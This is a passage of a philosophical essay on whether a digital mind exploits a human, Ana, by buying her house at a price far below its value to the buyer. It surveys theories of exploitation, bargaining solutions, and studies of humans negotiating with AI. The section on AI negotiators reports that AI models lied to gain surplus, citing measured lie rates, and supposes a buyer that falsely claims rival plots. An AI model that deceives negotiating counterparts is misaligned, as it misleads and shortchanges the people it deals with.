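He also considers what kind of right to a fair deal Ana could have. On one theory, having a right means being able to insist on it or waive it, so Ana can waive hers. On another, rights protect people's interests, and some may be too important to waive. But being ignored is worse for Ana's interests than getting $50 million from the unfair deal. If her interests gave her an unwaivable right against that deal, they should also give her a right not to be ignored, and hardly anyone thinks she has that right.

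A critic could reply that selling a watch cheaply as a favour is different from selling it cheaply because no one has offered more. Hillel Steiner points out that someone doing a favour would not want more money, whereas someone in an unfair deal would happily take it. Ferguson answers that a buyer may not know the seller's reason, so whether the buyer wronged the seller would depend partly on luck. That answer is less convincing here, because a digital mind that had studied Ana closely would know that she was not doing it a favour, and any buyer could ask.

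Ana's consent to the sale also may not waive her claim to a fair price. She agrees to exchange her house for $50 million but may still think the buyer should have offered more, just as a worker who signs a contract because nobody offers better pay may still think the pay is unfair. Justice Everywhere's *What do we owe the victims of exploitation?* argues that no one can dismiss victims' claims to redress because they benefited and consented. Ferguson would agree only when their consent was invalid.

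Ferguson therefore thinks wrongful exploitation requires invalid consent, for example because of fraud, coercion or pressure that stops someone from thinking properly. The exploiter uses one of these to obtain the unfair terms, so Ferguson regards the unfairness as secondary. He imagines an academic with a good salary who takes an unfairly paid side job to fund her photography. She understands the terms and could easily do without the job, so in his view her employer does not wrong her. Ana is in much the same position when she sells her house. Even if the fair price is $1 billion, Ferguson would say the buyer may pay her $50 million.

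In the hardship variant, if the buyer has a duty to help Ana and gets her to accept $1.9 million by threatening to walk away, it coerces her and her consent is invalid. At $50 million she would have sold without the threat, so it would make no difference. Ferguson admits that coercion cannot explain everything people dislike about exploitation, because most unfair deals are ones nobody has a duty to make.

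The vote sale is harder for him to classify because his argument covers only unfair terms. He leaves open whether consent can make it permissible to trade in things that should not be for sale. Ana also cannot consent on behalf of the citizens who lose influence because of her bargain.

### Unmet needs

Other accounts of exploitation focus on what we owe people in need rather than on how the two sides share the gains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder hold that when we deal with people whose basic needs are unmet, we owe it to them as human beings to help meet those needs. An exploiter instead treats their need as a chance to make money. Faraci describes a typical case, in which an owner pays a full-time worker too little to cover food and shelter, though she could pay him more and still make a profit. He accepts because he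 has no better way to get close to what he needs.

Comfortable Ana already has a home and savings, so on the needs account, buying her house is not exploitative, even at $400,001. Neither is buying her vote. Sample thinks people show disrespect when they trade in things that ought not to be for sale, which might include votes, but she accepts that this alone does not make a trade exploitative. In the hardship variant, a price of $1.9 million would leave Ana without a home or savings, so the buyer would exploit her. At $50 million, she could meet all her family's needs for the rest of their lives, so the deal would not be exploitative.

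This account's main problem is that rich people can exploit each other too. If one millionaire gets another's yacht for an unfairly low price, neither lacks anything they need. Sample and Snyder could reply that this hardly matters because the loser is still rich, but if Ana misses out on $950 million, her loss is too large to dismiss that way. Two very poor people can also trade fairly even though neither can afford to meet the other's needs, and a customer who buys one apple from a poor stallholder surely needn't pay her enough to live on for a day.

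### Unjust holdings

Karl Marx thought capitalists exploit workers because the workers own no land, factories or machines and have to sell their labour for less than the value of what they produce. Ana is selling land, not labour, so his account does not apply directly to her. Later writers have focused on the unequal ownership that makes cheap labour possible.

In Steiner's theory, a buyer exploits a seller if an earlier injustice causes the buyer to gain more, and the seller less, than they otherwise would. If someone unjustly deprived a worker of other jobs, and an employer can therefore pay him $2 an hour, the employer exploits him even without having had any part in the injustice. If the worker can get only $2 because he has no valuable skills, paying him that is not exploitation. In *Exploitation Takes Time*, Steiner distinguishes exploitation from robbery because victims of exploitation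 never owned what the exploiter gains from them.

If no injustice affected the price of Ana's house, the buyer does not exploit her at $50 million or even at $400,001. But suppose some digital minds had bribed officials to keep out of the country rival buyers who would have pushed the price up to $3 billion. Then the buyer exploits her at $50 million, whether or not it paid the bribes. It would still exploit her at $1 billion, which is 2,500 times what the house is worth to her and far more than she could need.

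The same test applies to her vote, though it covers only how injustice affected her price, not the harm to other citizens. In the hardship variant, the result depends on why she can't pay for the treatment. If the government had wrongly cancelled her health insurance, she might accept $1.9 million for fear of losing the only buyer, when she would otherwise have held out for $50 million. On Steiner's account, that price would be exploitative, but the same price would not be if she couldn't pay for the treatment because of bad luck alone.

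Many people will find that last verdict hard to accept. Zwolinski's example is a hiker who gets stranded in the desert through her own poor planning and meets a rescuer who demands everything she owns. No one treated her unjustly before the rescuer arrived, but he seems to exploit her. Defenders of accounts like Steiner's could reply that refusing to help her at a reasonable price is itself an injustice. Or they could deny that he exploits her, arguing that people would take more risks if rescuers always had to bear part of the cost.

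The economist John Roemer applied a similar idea to whole groups. In his theory, capitalists exploit a group if its members would be better off leaving society with an equal share, per person, of all the property, everyone else would be worse off if they did so, and everyone else currently dominates the group.

Suppose 100 humans own $100,000 each and 100 digital minds own $1 billion each. An equal share would be about $500 million, so if the humans left with that much each, they would gain and the digital minds would lose. If the digital minds also dominate the humans, they exploit them. Paying Ana $1 billion for her house would not change this, because the other 99 humans would still own $100,000 each.

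Digital minds would also make it hard to decide what counts as an equal share. If each of the 100 digital minds had a million copies and every copy counted as a person, an equal share would be only about $1,000, and the humans would be better off keeping what they had. By Roemer's test, the humans would then not be exploited, although ownership of the property had not changed. To use the test, we would first have to decide whether a mind that makes more copies of itself is entitled to more of the world's resources.

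Roemer's test does not specifically address Ana's vote or her child's illness. Both sales could be part of an exploitative economy, but so could every other sale in it. The political theorist Jon Elster found a case where the test seems to go wrong without its condition about domination. Two groups have equal property and do not trade. One works hard for religious reasons, but only while it can look down on the idle group next door. The idle group works little because it wrongly blames long hours for its neighbours' grim way of life. If the idle group left with its share of the property, it would work more and prosper, while the religious group would lose its motivation. The religious group would therefore count as exploiting the idle one, which is hard to believe. Roemer added the domination condition to exclude such cases, but admitted he had no clear account of what domination was.

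### Domination

The philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis centres his theory of exploitation on domination. In his view, one person exploits another by having power over them, getting them to do something because of that power, and making money from it, even if the terms are fair. His survey, *Exploitation* (2017), lists domination among the accounts based on freedom rather than benefit or respect.

Ana could refuse to sell her house and go on living as before. She sells because she wants the money, so the buyer does not seem to dominate her. If she instead sold because she feared that the buyer would otherwise buy out the rest of her street, she would be giving in to its power, even if it paid her $50 million.

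The vote sale looks much worse on this account. Suppose the buyer pays Ana $2.5 million after each election in which she votes as it directs, and uses her vote to obtain laws that make it richer. She obeys because the buyer can stop paying her. Raising the payment to $50 million per election would give her more to lose by disobeying, and so increase the buyer's power over her.

Richard Arneson objects that people often profit from someone else's weakness without doing anything wrong. For example, a man might sell a sandwich at a reasonable price to a hungry woman who has forgotten her lunch. He profits from her need, but it is hard to see what he has done wrong. Vrousalis could reply that the man has no real power over her if she can buy lunch elsewhere. But selling her the sandwich at the normal price would still seem fine even if his were the only shop for miles. Arneson concludes that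 taking advantage of a weakness is wrong only if the result is unfair.

The objection is weaker when someone has much more at stake than lunch. In the hardship variant, the buyer has power over whether Ana's child gets treated. If the buyer reminds her that nobody else will pay, and she sells for that reason, then on Vrousalis's account it exploits her even at $50 million. It could avoid this by paying the $2 million for the treatment before mentioning the house. That would cost 0.02% of what the plot is worth to the buyer, and Ana could then refuse the $50 million without putting her child at risk.

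## What is a fair share when one side is vastly richer?

Wertheimer and Ferguson both need a fair price for Ana's house before they can say whether the buyer takes unfair advantage of her at $50 million. The fair price of $1 billion used so far was only assumed. Philosophers and economists have proposed several ways to find a fair price, and with a buyer this rich, these methods give prices from about $400,000 to more than $9 billion. The calculations for Ana's sale below are illustrative and do not come from the works discussed.

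The plot is worth $10 billion to the buyer and the house is worth $400,000 to Ana, so the sale creates a surplus of $9.9996 billion. At a price of $50 million, Ana gets $49.6 million of this, or about 0.5%, which looks mean. But the offer looks very generous compared with her current wealth, which would rise roughly a hundredfold, from $500,000 to $50.1 million, if we count the house at her own valuation.

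### Splitting the gain equally

The simplest proposal is that a sale is fair when both sides gain the same amount. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a used television whose owner would accept $50 and whose buyer would pay $100. At $75, each gains $25. The halfway price for Ana's house is $5.0002 billion, at which each side would gain just under $5 billion.

An equal split is attractive because neither side could produce any of the surplus alone. The buyer needs Ana's plot, even if the plot is worth $10 billion only because of something the buyer knows how to do with it. An equal split also explains why some low wages seem unfair. If a worker produces $10 an hour, could survive on $2 and gets $3, the employer takes $7 of the $8 surplus.

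The case of the lost hiker who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water is a more serious problem for the view that exploiting someone means taking most of the surplus. Suppose the water saves her life, which she values at $1 million, and is worth almost nothing to the seller. She then gets 99.9% of the surplus and he gets 0.1%, so on this view she exploits him. An equal split would put the price at about $500,000, so he could charge 500 times as much and still be dealing fairly.

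The equal split fails here because a desperate person gains enormously from almost any deal that meets her need. If Ana's child is ill and saving the child is worth more than $10 billion to her, she too gets over half of the surplus even at $1.9 million, the price that leaves her with no house or savings, so an equal split would require her to accept even less.

A small share of the surplus does not by itself show that someone is a victim. The water seller gets 0.1%, and nobody considers him a victim. Anyone who objects to Ana's 0.5% needs a reason other than its size.

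### The Nash bargaining solution

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed dividing the surplus by utility, a number that represents how strongly someone prefers an outcome, instead of by money. Let u be a side's utility with the deal and d its utility without one. Nash's solution is the deal that maximises the product of the two gains:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Nash showed that only this rule meets four conditions. It never wastes a possible gain, and it treats the two sides alike if their positions are alike. Its result also stays the same if we change the units of either side's utility, or if we remove options that the two sides would not have chosen anyway.

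If every dollar matters equally to both sides, the solution is to split the gains equally. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, the owner of a phone would accept as little as $100 and a buyer would pay up to $200. At $150, the product of their gains is 50 × 50, or 2,500, while at $140 it is 40 × 60, or 2,400.

But extra dollars do not matter equally to Ana and the buyer. If the buyer's fortune is large enough, the ten-billionth dollar is worth about as much to it as the first, so its utility is roughly linear in money. For Ana, assume that utility rises with the logarithm of wealth, which means that each doubling of her wealth is worth the same to her. If p is the price, the product is

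(10,000,000,000 − p) × ln((100,000 + p) / 500,000)

where $100,000 is her savings and $500,000 is her wealth if she keeps the house.

| Price | Ana's gain in utility | Buyer's gain in billions of dollars | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 4.61 | 9.95 | 45.8 |
| $400 million | 6.68 | 9.60 | 64.2 |
| $1.14 billion | 7.73 | 8.86 | 68.5 |
| $5 billion | 9.21 | 5.00 | 46.1 |
| $9.9 billion | 9.89 | 0.10 | 1.0 |

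The product is largest at an offer of about $1.14 billion, which gives Ana 11% of the surplus. The $50 million offer and the equal split have almost the same product, so by Nash's measure they are about equally bad.

Ana gets less than half because extra money quickly becomes less important to her. Raising the price from $1.14 billion to $5 billion would increase her gain in utility by only 19%, but would cut the buyer's gain by 44%. She therefore has less reason than the buyer to risk losing the deal. She would accept at most a 16% chance of no deal to get $5 billion instead of $1.14 billion, while the buyer would accept up to a 44% chance to avoid paying the higher price.

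That is a sensible account of who would give way in hard bargaining, but it seems an odd reason for Ana to *deserve* less. If she valued the house at the same $400,000 but already had $100 million in savings, the Nash price would double to about $2.3 billion.

Her child's illness would lower the price. Suppose she values saving the child as much as multiplying her wealth by 22,000. Any deal that pays for the treatment then benefits her so much that further money adds relatively little, and the Nash price falls to about $560 million. The buyer saves more than half a billion dollars, even though the plot is worth as much as before.

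A related worry in the encyclopedia is that bargaining solutions take as given what each side would have without a deal. In its example, a traveller has to sell her phone quickly because a thief has emptied her hotel room. With more time she might have got $1,000, but the Nash price reflects her need for cash now. Guzmán and Munger's rule would remove this kind of effect in Ana's case, because the buyer would have to bargain as if somebody else had paid for the treatment.

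*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models humans and AI systems as two large groups that bargain, using a version of Nash's solution. This version gives extra weight to the side with more bargaining power, which can come from patience, speed or the ability to commit to a position. Almost any price can be a solution if the weights are unequal enough. For example, the solution for Ana's house is $50 million if the buyer has about 43 times her weight. The weights may help predict a lopsided bargain, but they don't make it fair, and Mohseni says that some outcomes would be judged differently under a standard of fair division.

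Mohseni also warns that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks fail. For humans, that could be less than they had before the AI systems existed. The buyer has promised Ana that she can go on living as before, so she can't lose by bargaining. The ten households that each feared being left alone on their street had no such protection.

### Which competition should we imagine?

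Wertheimer uses the competitive market price as his standard, so he doesn't have to decide how to divide the surplus. The market is hypothetical, and neither side in it can use undue pressure or better information against the other. His test works well for the hiker. If several people were selling water, competition would bring the price down to a few dollars, however thirsty she was.

For Ana's plot, the answer depends on who competes. If many other plots would suit the buyer just as well, and their owners value them about as much as Ana values hers, the owners would undercut one another until the price was near $400,000. If only Ana's plot suits the buyer and a rival digital mind would pay $9 billion for it, bidding would push the price to just above $9 billion. If the rival also valued it at $10 billion, Ana would get the whole surplus.

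In the original example there is one buyer and one suitable plot. To apply Wertheimer's test, we have to imagine either more sellers or more buyers, and that choice determines the price.

Locke treated selling an anchor to a ship in distress differently from selling corn in a shortage, and the distinction might help here. He imagined a merchant with two ships full of corn, one bound for Dunkirk, where people are close to famine, and the other for Ostend, where conditions are normal. Locke thought the merchant could charge more in Dunkirk, provided people there could afford it. If he did not, speculators would buy his corn and resell it at the higher price. Merchants also need good profits in some ports to make up for losses in others. But someone who raised the price of an anchor for a ship in distress would be charging more because of one person's distress, not a general shortage.

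On this view, it matters whether many digital minds want land like Ana's. If hundreds of them need a rare mineral under her street, her plot is like corn in Dunkirk, and she may charge the high market price. If only this buyer wants it, the market price is what other people would pay for an ordinary house, and Locke's rule would seem to forbid Ana to charge much more than $400,000. That is hard to accept, because the buyer would only miss a profit without her plot, whereas a captain without an anchor may lose his ship.

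Wertheimer's condition about information is also hard to apply. As the encyclopedia points out, information is often expensive to get, and people may fairly profit from what they know. Suppose the buyer spent $300 million surveying thousands of plots before it found that Ana's was worth $10 billion. If the law made buyers hand over all the gain, nobody would pay for surveys, and Ana's land would remain an ordinary house plot. This is a good reason to let the buyer recover the cost of its surveys and earn a profit on them, but not to let it keep $9.95 billion.

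### Could Ana exploit the buyer?

Suppose Ana finds out what the plot is worth and refuses to sell for less than $9.9 billion. The buyer would still gain $100 million, so it is better off paying if she won't lower her price. Ana would get 99% of the surplus, which is $4.9 billion more than an equal split would give her and nearly nine times the Nash price.

Most accounts of exploitation would still not count her as an exploiter. Sample and Snyder would not object, because the buyer has no unmet needs. Vrousalis's account requires domination, and it is hard to say that she dominates a buyer that can walk away with its fortune intact. On Ferguson's account, her beliefs also matter, and she might sincerely think owners may ask any price for their homes. She would be closer to exploiting the buyer if she thought $5 billion was the fair price and demanded $9.9 billion anyway.

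The buyer's wealth is only part of the reason we don't pity it. Suppose a poor digital mind earns only enough to cover its running costs and will shut down unless it can lay a cable under Ana's garden. If she demands everything it will ever earn, she is acting like the man who sells water in the desert. A rich buyer could also be acting for others. If it needs the plot to keep a million poor digital minds running, Ana's $9.9 billion may come out of the money they live on.

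A high demand can also destroy the whole surplus when a project needs several owners to agree. The owners on Ana's street had little bargaining power when the buyer could use each plot separately. But if the ten plots are worth $10 billion to the buyer only as a set, every owner has a veto. Each may hope to sell last and demand $1.1 billion. The total would then be $11 billion, so the buyer would give up and all ten households would lose the chance to become very rich.

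Economists call owners who do this *hold-outs*. Governments often deal with them through compulsory purchase at ordinary market value. That may be reasonable for a hospital or a railway, but here it would give the ten owners about $4 million in total and leave almost all the surplus to the buyer. A better rule might let eight of the ten owners accept an offer on behalf of everyone, as long as all ten get the same price. At $500 million each, the owners would receive half of what the plots are worth to the buyer. The rule would still force out an owner who didn't want to leave at any price, which is a serious objection if the buyer only wants a larger profit.

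### When a dollar does more for one side

Another approach is to compare how much the sale improves each side's well-being. This becomes very difficult if the buyer is a super-beneficiary as well as rich.

Suppose Ana gains one unit of well-being each time her wealth doubles, while the buyer gains one unit from every $1 million. Their gains would be equal at a price of about $9.986 billion, where Ana would gain about 14.3 units and the buyer would gain the same from only $14.3 million. Their total well-being would be highest at a price of about $1.3 million, nearly $10 billion lower, because above that an extra dollar does more for the buyer than for Ana. The Nash price stays at $1.14 billion, because multiplying the buyer's utility by a constant does not change which price maximizes the product of their gains.

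We would also struggle to verify that the buyer gains one unit from every $1 million. Shulman and Bostrom point out that in the standard theory of utility, the strength of a preference is meaningful only relative to the same agent's other preferences. If we double all of an agent's utilities, its choices stay the same. So we can't tell from the buyer's choices alone whether it wants the plot more than Ana wants her house.

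One solution is to put everyone's preferences on a common scale so that each mind has equal influence. Shulman and Bostrom object that a digital thermostat might then count as much as a psychologically complex mind. Such a scale would also ignore the emotions we usually use to judge how badly someone wants something, and powerful agents might not accept it as a basis for cooperation. We could instead weight preferences by bargaining power, but they think this comes very close to "might makes right". It also would not help people who want to protect the vulnerable.

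Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise that doesn't require a precise comparison between the two sides, though it concerns the division of all resources rather than the price of one plot. They compare three policies: give everything to humans, give everything to super-beneficiaries, or give 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. For someone who wants to maximise total well-being, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think it may also be at least 90% as good for humans as having everything, because digital minds could make the world so much richer. People who are unsure which side has the stronger moral claim could therefore support the split in case they favour the wrong side.

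How good the compromise is for humans depends on how much richer the world becomes. Assuming humans own everything today, a 0.01% share keeps them as rich as they are now only if total wealth grows at least 10,000-fold. If it grows only 1,000-fold, they lose 90% of what they have.

It also depends on how quickly extra wealth stops making people better off. In Mohseni's model, humans' payoff levels off as they get richer:

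1 − e^(−sx)

where x is their share of all resources and s is how much more productive those resources are than before AI. If x is 0.01%, a 33,000-fold increase in productivity gives humans 90% of the extra benefit they would get from keeping everything. But if well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth, as in Ana's Nash calculation, the same growth gives them only about 11% of the extra benefit. To reach 90%, total wealth would have to grow by a factor of 10⁴⁰. So the 90% estimate is plausible if people soon have all they could want, but not if they continue to benefit from every doubling.

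Ana's $50 million is generous by this standard, since 0.01% of the surplus from her plot is just under $1 million. But the compromise appeals because humans as a group would have a small share of an astronomical total, and because the rest would benefit super-beneficiaries enormously. A rich buyer may benefit no more from a dollar than Ana does. Shulman and Bostrom also leave open how humans would divide their 0.01%, so the policy could make humanity rich on average while leaving Ana with nothing.

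### How people fare against AI negotiators

In practice, the price of Ana's house would depend on how well she and the buyer bargained. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with AI systems in a three-player trading game. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. Green chips were worth 50 cents each to everyone, while each player had private values of between 10 cents and $1 for the other colours. Players could gain by trading colours they valued less for colours they valued more, and the people kept their gains in real money.

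Groups of language models and groups of Bayesian agents, programs that infer what other players want from the trades those players accept or reject, then played from the same starting positions. In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the largest possible total gain and GPT-4o achieved 62%. The Bayesian agents reached 74% to 80% across the versions. They asked for more chips than they offered, and other players often refused. GPT-4o tended to offer more chips than it asked for.

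People and AI systems never played against each other in this experiment, so it doesn't show who would have come out ahead. The Bayesian agents earned their high score by trading with one another. The most relevant finding for Ana is that people usually offered about one chip for one chip. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), which reports a later experiment with the same game, says this idea of fairness limited people's gains. Players could see how many chips changed hands, but not how much each side gained. Ana might similarly compare $50 million with the prices of other houses, which she can look up, and never ask what her plot is worth to the buyer.

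In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), business students at the end of a negotiation course tried to sell a property to GPT-5, and neither side knew the other's limit. The students got 39.7% of the surplus on average in the 68 sessions analysed. In 40 sessions about a job offer with several terms, they got 53.8%, which was not significantly different from half.

The second result is better than one might expect. *From Overload to Convergence* (2026) cites research in which people bargained worse as the number of issues grew, while AI systems performed consistently. But the students had just been coached in this kind of negotiation, and GPT-5 is no longer the strongest model.

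If Ana did as well as the students with the property, she would get about $4 billion. So GPT-5's advantage over trained negotiators is far too small to explain a share of 0.5%. If she ends up with $50 million, it is more likely because she doesn't know how much the buyer would pay, or is so pleased with the offer that she doesn't ask for more.

Real buyers might also lie. When Zhu and colleagues had AI systems negotiate with one another, those that lied more than their opponents tended to get slightly more of the surplus. Many models lied more when only the price was at stake, perhaps because claims about urgency or rival offers are hard to check. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate, as judged by other AI models, was 23.3% in negotiations over several issues and 50.4% in those over price alone. Ana's buyer tells the truth, but a less honest one could falsely claim to have found another suitable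 plot.

Current AI systems do not always make good use of a strong bargaining position. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that language models gave away more when they had good alternatives than when they had poor ones. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), telling an AI seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer and slightly hurt the seller. But *Towards Fair and Trustworthy Agent-to-Agent Negotiations in Consumer Settings* (2025) found that more capable models got better deals as both buyers and sellers. According to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, shoppers whose agents were weaker than the seller's paid about 2% more than they would have with equally capable ones.

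People may not notice such a disadvantage. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave 69 of its employees $100 each and had Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for them. In two of the market's four runs, it secretly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 as their agent, with equal probability.

The same item sold for $2.68 more on average when Opus was the seller, and for $2.45 less when Opus was the buyer. These differences were large, since the median price was only $12. One person's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. But participants rated the fairness of Opus's and Haiku's deals almost the same, at an average of 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred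 what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them.

Anthropic calls this a pilot with self-selected volunteers. They were trading cheap goods with colleagues, and might have looked more closely at the sale of a house. But the result is consistent with how people traded chips. A price can seem fair because it looks normal, even if a better negotiator would have got much more.

### Rival bids and independent valuations

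If Ana can't tell whether $50 million is a good price, she could auction the plot, which would not require her to know anything about it. If a rival digital mind would pay $9 billion, the bidding would show it.

An auction helps only if someone else values the plot highly. If the only other bidders are families who want a home, the bidding may stop near $400,000, and Ana would have done better to take the $50 million. She could protect herself by setting a minimum price of $50 million, but the buyer might then bid exactly that. The bidders also have to be real competitors. Copies of a single mind might agree not to bid against one another, in which case Ana would in effect be bargaining with one buyer, however many copies took part.

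Ana could have an AI agent look for buyers. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes how an agent negotiating separately with several buyers must divide its time between sounding out many of them to find the one with the highest hidden valuation and bargaining hard with that one. But Project Deal suggests that Ana might not notice if her agent was weaker than the buyer's.

An independent valuation would help her if it estimated what the plot is worth to this buyer. A surveyor who looked at recent sales nearby would tell her that the house was worth about $400,000, which would make her even more grateful for $50 million. To estimate the plot's value to the buyer, the valuer might need to see the buyer's plans, and the buyer has little reason to show them unless the law requires it.

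Letting the valuer set the price would be harder still. The political philosopher Brian Barry argued that each side will reject an arbitrator if it expects to do better by bargaining directly. A buyer that expects to get the house for $50 million will not agree to an arbitrator who might award Ana $1.14 billion. A law could require arbitration, but legislators would have to decide whether the arbitrator should use the Nash price, an equal split or something else.

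Ana could avoid some of these problems by asking for $50 million now and 10% of whatever the buyer later makes from the plot above that amount. If the plot turns out to be worth $10 billion, she will get another $995 million without having had to estimate its value. She would need an auditor to check the buyer's accounts. If the buyer would rather not open them, it could offer a larger fixed sum instead.

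## Is refusing a very good offer an informed choice?

Ana may also turn the $50 million down. By her own valuation that would cost her $49.6 million, and her friends would probably ask whether she had understood the offer. They would be less likely to ask this if she accepted, although either answer could be based on a mistake. Research ethicists have mostly worried about people who say yes when they should say no, while doctors often worry about the reverse.

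### A patient who refused a test

An *informed refusal* is a refusal by someone who adequately understands what they are giving up. In *Truman v. Thomas* (1980), the Supreme Court of California considered what a doctor must do to make a patient's refusal informed. Claude Thomas was Rena Truman's family doctor for six years but never gave her a Pap smear, which can detect cervical cancer early. He testified that he had often told her she needed one and she had refused at least twice because she could not afford it. But he had never told her what the test was for or that she might die without it. She died of cervical cancer in 1970, aged 30. Expert witnesses said that a test at any time between 1964 and 1969 would probably have found the tumour early enough to save her.

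Her children sued. Thomas argued that doctors owe explanations only to patients who accept a procedure, and that a patient who rejects her doctor's advice should ask what might happen. The court disagreed, four to three, because patients who refuse know no more about medicine than patients who consent. A doctor must always explain the possible consequences of refusing a recommended treatment if it is risky, and must explain them for a risk-free treatment once the patient indicates that she will refuse it.

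The court overturned the verdict in Thomas's favour because the trial judge had not let the jury consider this duty. It did not decide that Thomas had caused Truman's death, and her children could still lose if a jury thought she would have refused the test anyway. The court also rejected their claim that Thomas should have performed the test regardless, because the decision was hers. The dissenting judges feared that doctors would spend most of the day explaining tests to healthy people.

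The duty depends on the patient's trust in her doctor. The court stressed that Thomas was not dealing with Truman at arm's length, as buyers and sellers normally do. So this reasoning doesn't give the buyer of Ana's plot a duty to explain what she would lose by keeping it. Ana doesn't need to be told that $50 million is a lot of money, but she may not know that the plot is worth $10 billion to the buyer, so she may think she is refusing the best price she could get.

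The case for a duty is stronger when the buyer wants to change Ana's mind, because the buyer may be the only one who understands the procedure. But a doctor who explains the dangers of refusing treatment usually wants the patient to be well, whereas the buyer wants Ana's conviction gone. Anything the buyer tells Ana about what she would miss by refusing is also an argument for selling, so she would do better to get this information from an independent adviser.

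### Does saying no take more competence than saying yes?

A patient can hear every relevant fact and still be unable to use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* lists four abilities that most writers require of the patient: communicating a choice, understanding the facts, appreciating that they apply to her, and reasoning about them. Doctors can make the mistake of leaving a decision to someone who can't make it, or of taking it away from someone who can.

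In *Deciding for Others* (1989), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued that the level of ability required of a patient should rise with the risk of the patient's choice, a standard known as the *sliding scale*. A patient who refuses a simple life-saving operation has to show better understanding and reasoning than one who agrees to it, so the same patient could be competent to accept the operation but not to refuse it.

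The philosopher Mark Wicclair objected to this asymmetry. Accepting and refusing are answers to the same question, so someone who can weigh up the operation well enough to accept it should also be able to refuse it. *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* accepts this point but keeps part of the sliding scale. If one option is dangerous, the choice may require more ability, whichever option the person prefers.

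Ethicists disagree about whether the standard for decision-making capacity should depend on how risky the decision is. In *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, Berens and Kim (2022) found 41 publications that took a side, 22 of which supported a risk-sensitive standard. Most supporters relied on its intuitive appeal and practical merits, while critics mainly worried about paternalism.

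*Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study with hospital psychiatrists, describes how the standard can work. An assessor judged that a woman with anorexia and a swallowing disorder could not decide for herself what to eat. A speech therapist then explained that some foods were less likely to choke her than people had thought, and a psychiatrist judged that she could decide after all. It seems odd that a fact about choking should change our view of her mind. A defender of the sliding scale would reply that doctors are also deciding whether to overrule her, and have less reason to when the danger is small.

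The sliding scale gives strange results for Ana if a lost gain counts as a risk. Refusing $1 billion costs her about twenty times as much as refusing $50 million, so it would require more competence, although either refusal leaves her in the same house with the same savings. A rich enough buyer could make almost anyone count as incompetent to refuse by raising the price. It seems better to count only ways in which her life could become worse than it is now. Selling the plot and keeping it then both carry little risk. A change to her mind carries a large risk, so deciding about it should require more competence. In the hardship variant, refusing is also dangerous, because her child goes untreated.

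If doctors find that a patient lacks capacity, someone else may authorise treatment she has refused. Even *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference*, which defends a risk-sensitive test, warns that being judged incompetent can seriously impair a person's ability to live by her own values. Hardly anyone would want a court to sell Ana's house because she had declined a good price. People who think she is making a mistake can give her information and ask questions, but should leave the decision to her.

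Questioning only the people who refuse an offer can be unfair. Suppose 100 people receive an offer. Eighty accept and twenty refuse, and a quarter of each group have misunderstood it. An adviser who questions only those who refuse can correct five mistakes but will miss the other twenty, and anyone who changes their answer will switch to accepting, which favours the buyer. The adviser should question both groups unless one answer would be much more harmful if mistaken, or much harder to undo, as accepting a change to Ana's mind would be.

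### Land that is not for sale

Ana's refusal is puzzling because she would have sold for $400,000. Either that was not her real price, or she objects to something other than losing the house. To tell whether her choice was informed, we need to know why she refused, because new information would remove some reasons for refusing but not others.

Someone may refuse a very good offer because the thing is not for sale. The Sioux give this reason for refusing payment for the Black Hills of South Dakota, which the United States took from them in the nineteenth century. According to Teaching American History's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*, a court found that the land had been worth $17.1 million in 1877 and awarded another $88 million in interest. The Supreme Court upheld the award in 1980, and the tribes have refused it ever since.

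The money has stayed in trust and grown. The Christian Science Monitor's *When $1 billion isn't enough* put it at over $1.3 billion in 2023, while Teaching American History gives an undated figure of more than $2 billion. In 2025 a CNN reporter asked the government for the latest total. Frank Star Comes Out, president of the Oglala Sioux Tribe, called the request an "underhanded way" to get the tribe to accept the award implicitly, according to ICT's *Black Hills still not for sale*.

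The tribes told PBS (2011) that the land was never for sale and that taking the money would amount to selling it. A statement in ICT's *The Black Hills Are Not for Sale* adds that their forefathers told them to accept no payment for land claims, and that they must protect future generations. They want the land itself, and McGraw Hill's *Oceti Sakowin Fight for Ownership of the Black Hills* (2025) describes a plan to ask Congress to return the federally owned parts.

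It would be hard to call this refusal uninformed. The tribes have had decades to think about it, and Teaching American History describes the Sioux as some of the poorest people in the country, so they have every reason to know what the money could do. A more exact figure would not answer their objection, which is not that the sum is too small. Unlike Ana's refusal, theirs does not let them keep the hills, but they believe it preserves their claim to them.

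Ana cannot give this reason for keeping her house if she would happily sell it to a family for $400,000. She could give the same reason for keeping her conviction. She would then need to have thought about what her principle commits her to, for example if her child fell ill, but she would not need to know whether the buyer might offer $1 billion.

### A buyer the seller does not trust

Ana might instead distrust the buyer. Gioino (2026), in *Meet the 82-year-old Kentucky grandma who turned down $26 million*, reports on Ida Huddleston and her daughter Delsia Bare. A company described only as a major artificial intelligence firm wanted their farmland for a data centre. It offered Huddleston about $60,000 an acre for 71 acres and Bare $48,000 an acre for 463, when farmland in the county usually sold for about $6,000 an acre.

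Bare signed a contract at first, partly because, she said, she feared the company would invoke eminent domain, the legal power to force a sale. She also said the developers pressing her would not identify themselves. She and her mother later pulled out. Her acceptance seems less informed than her refusal, since she had signed under pressure without knowing who was buying.

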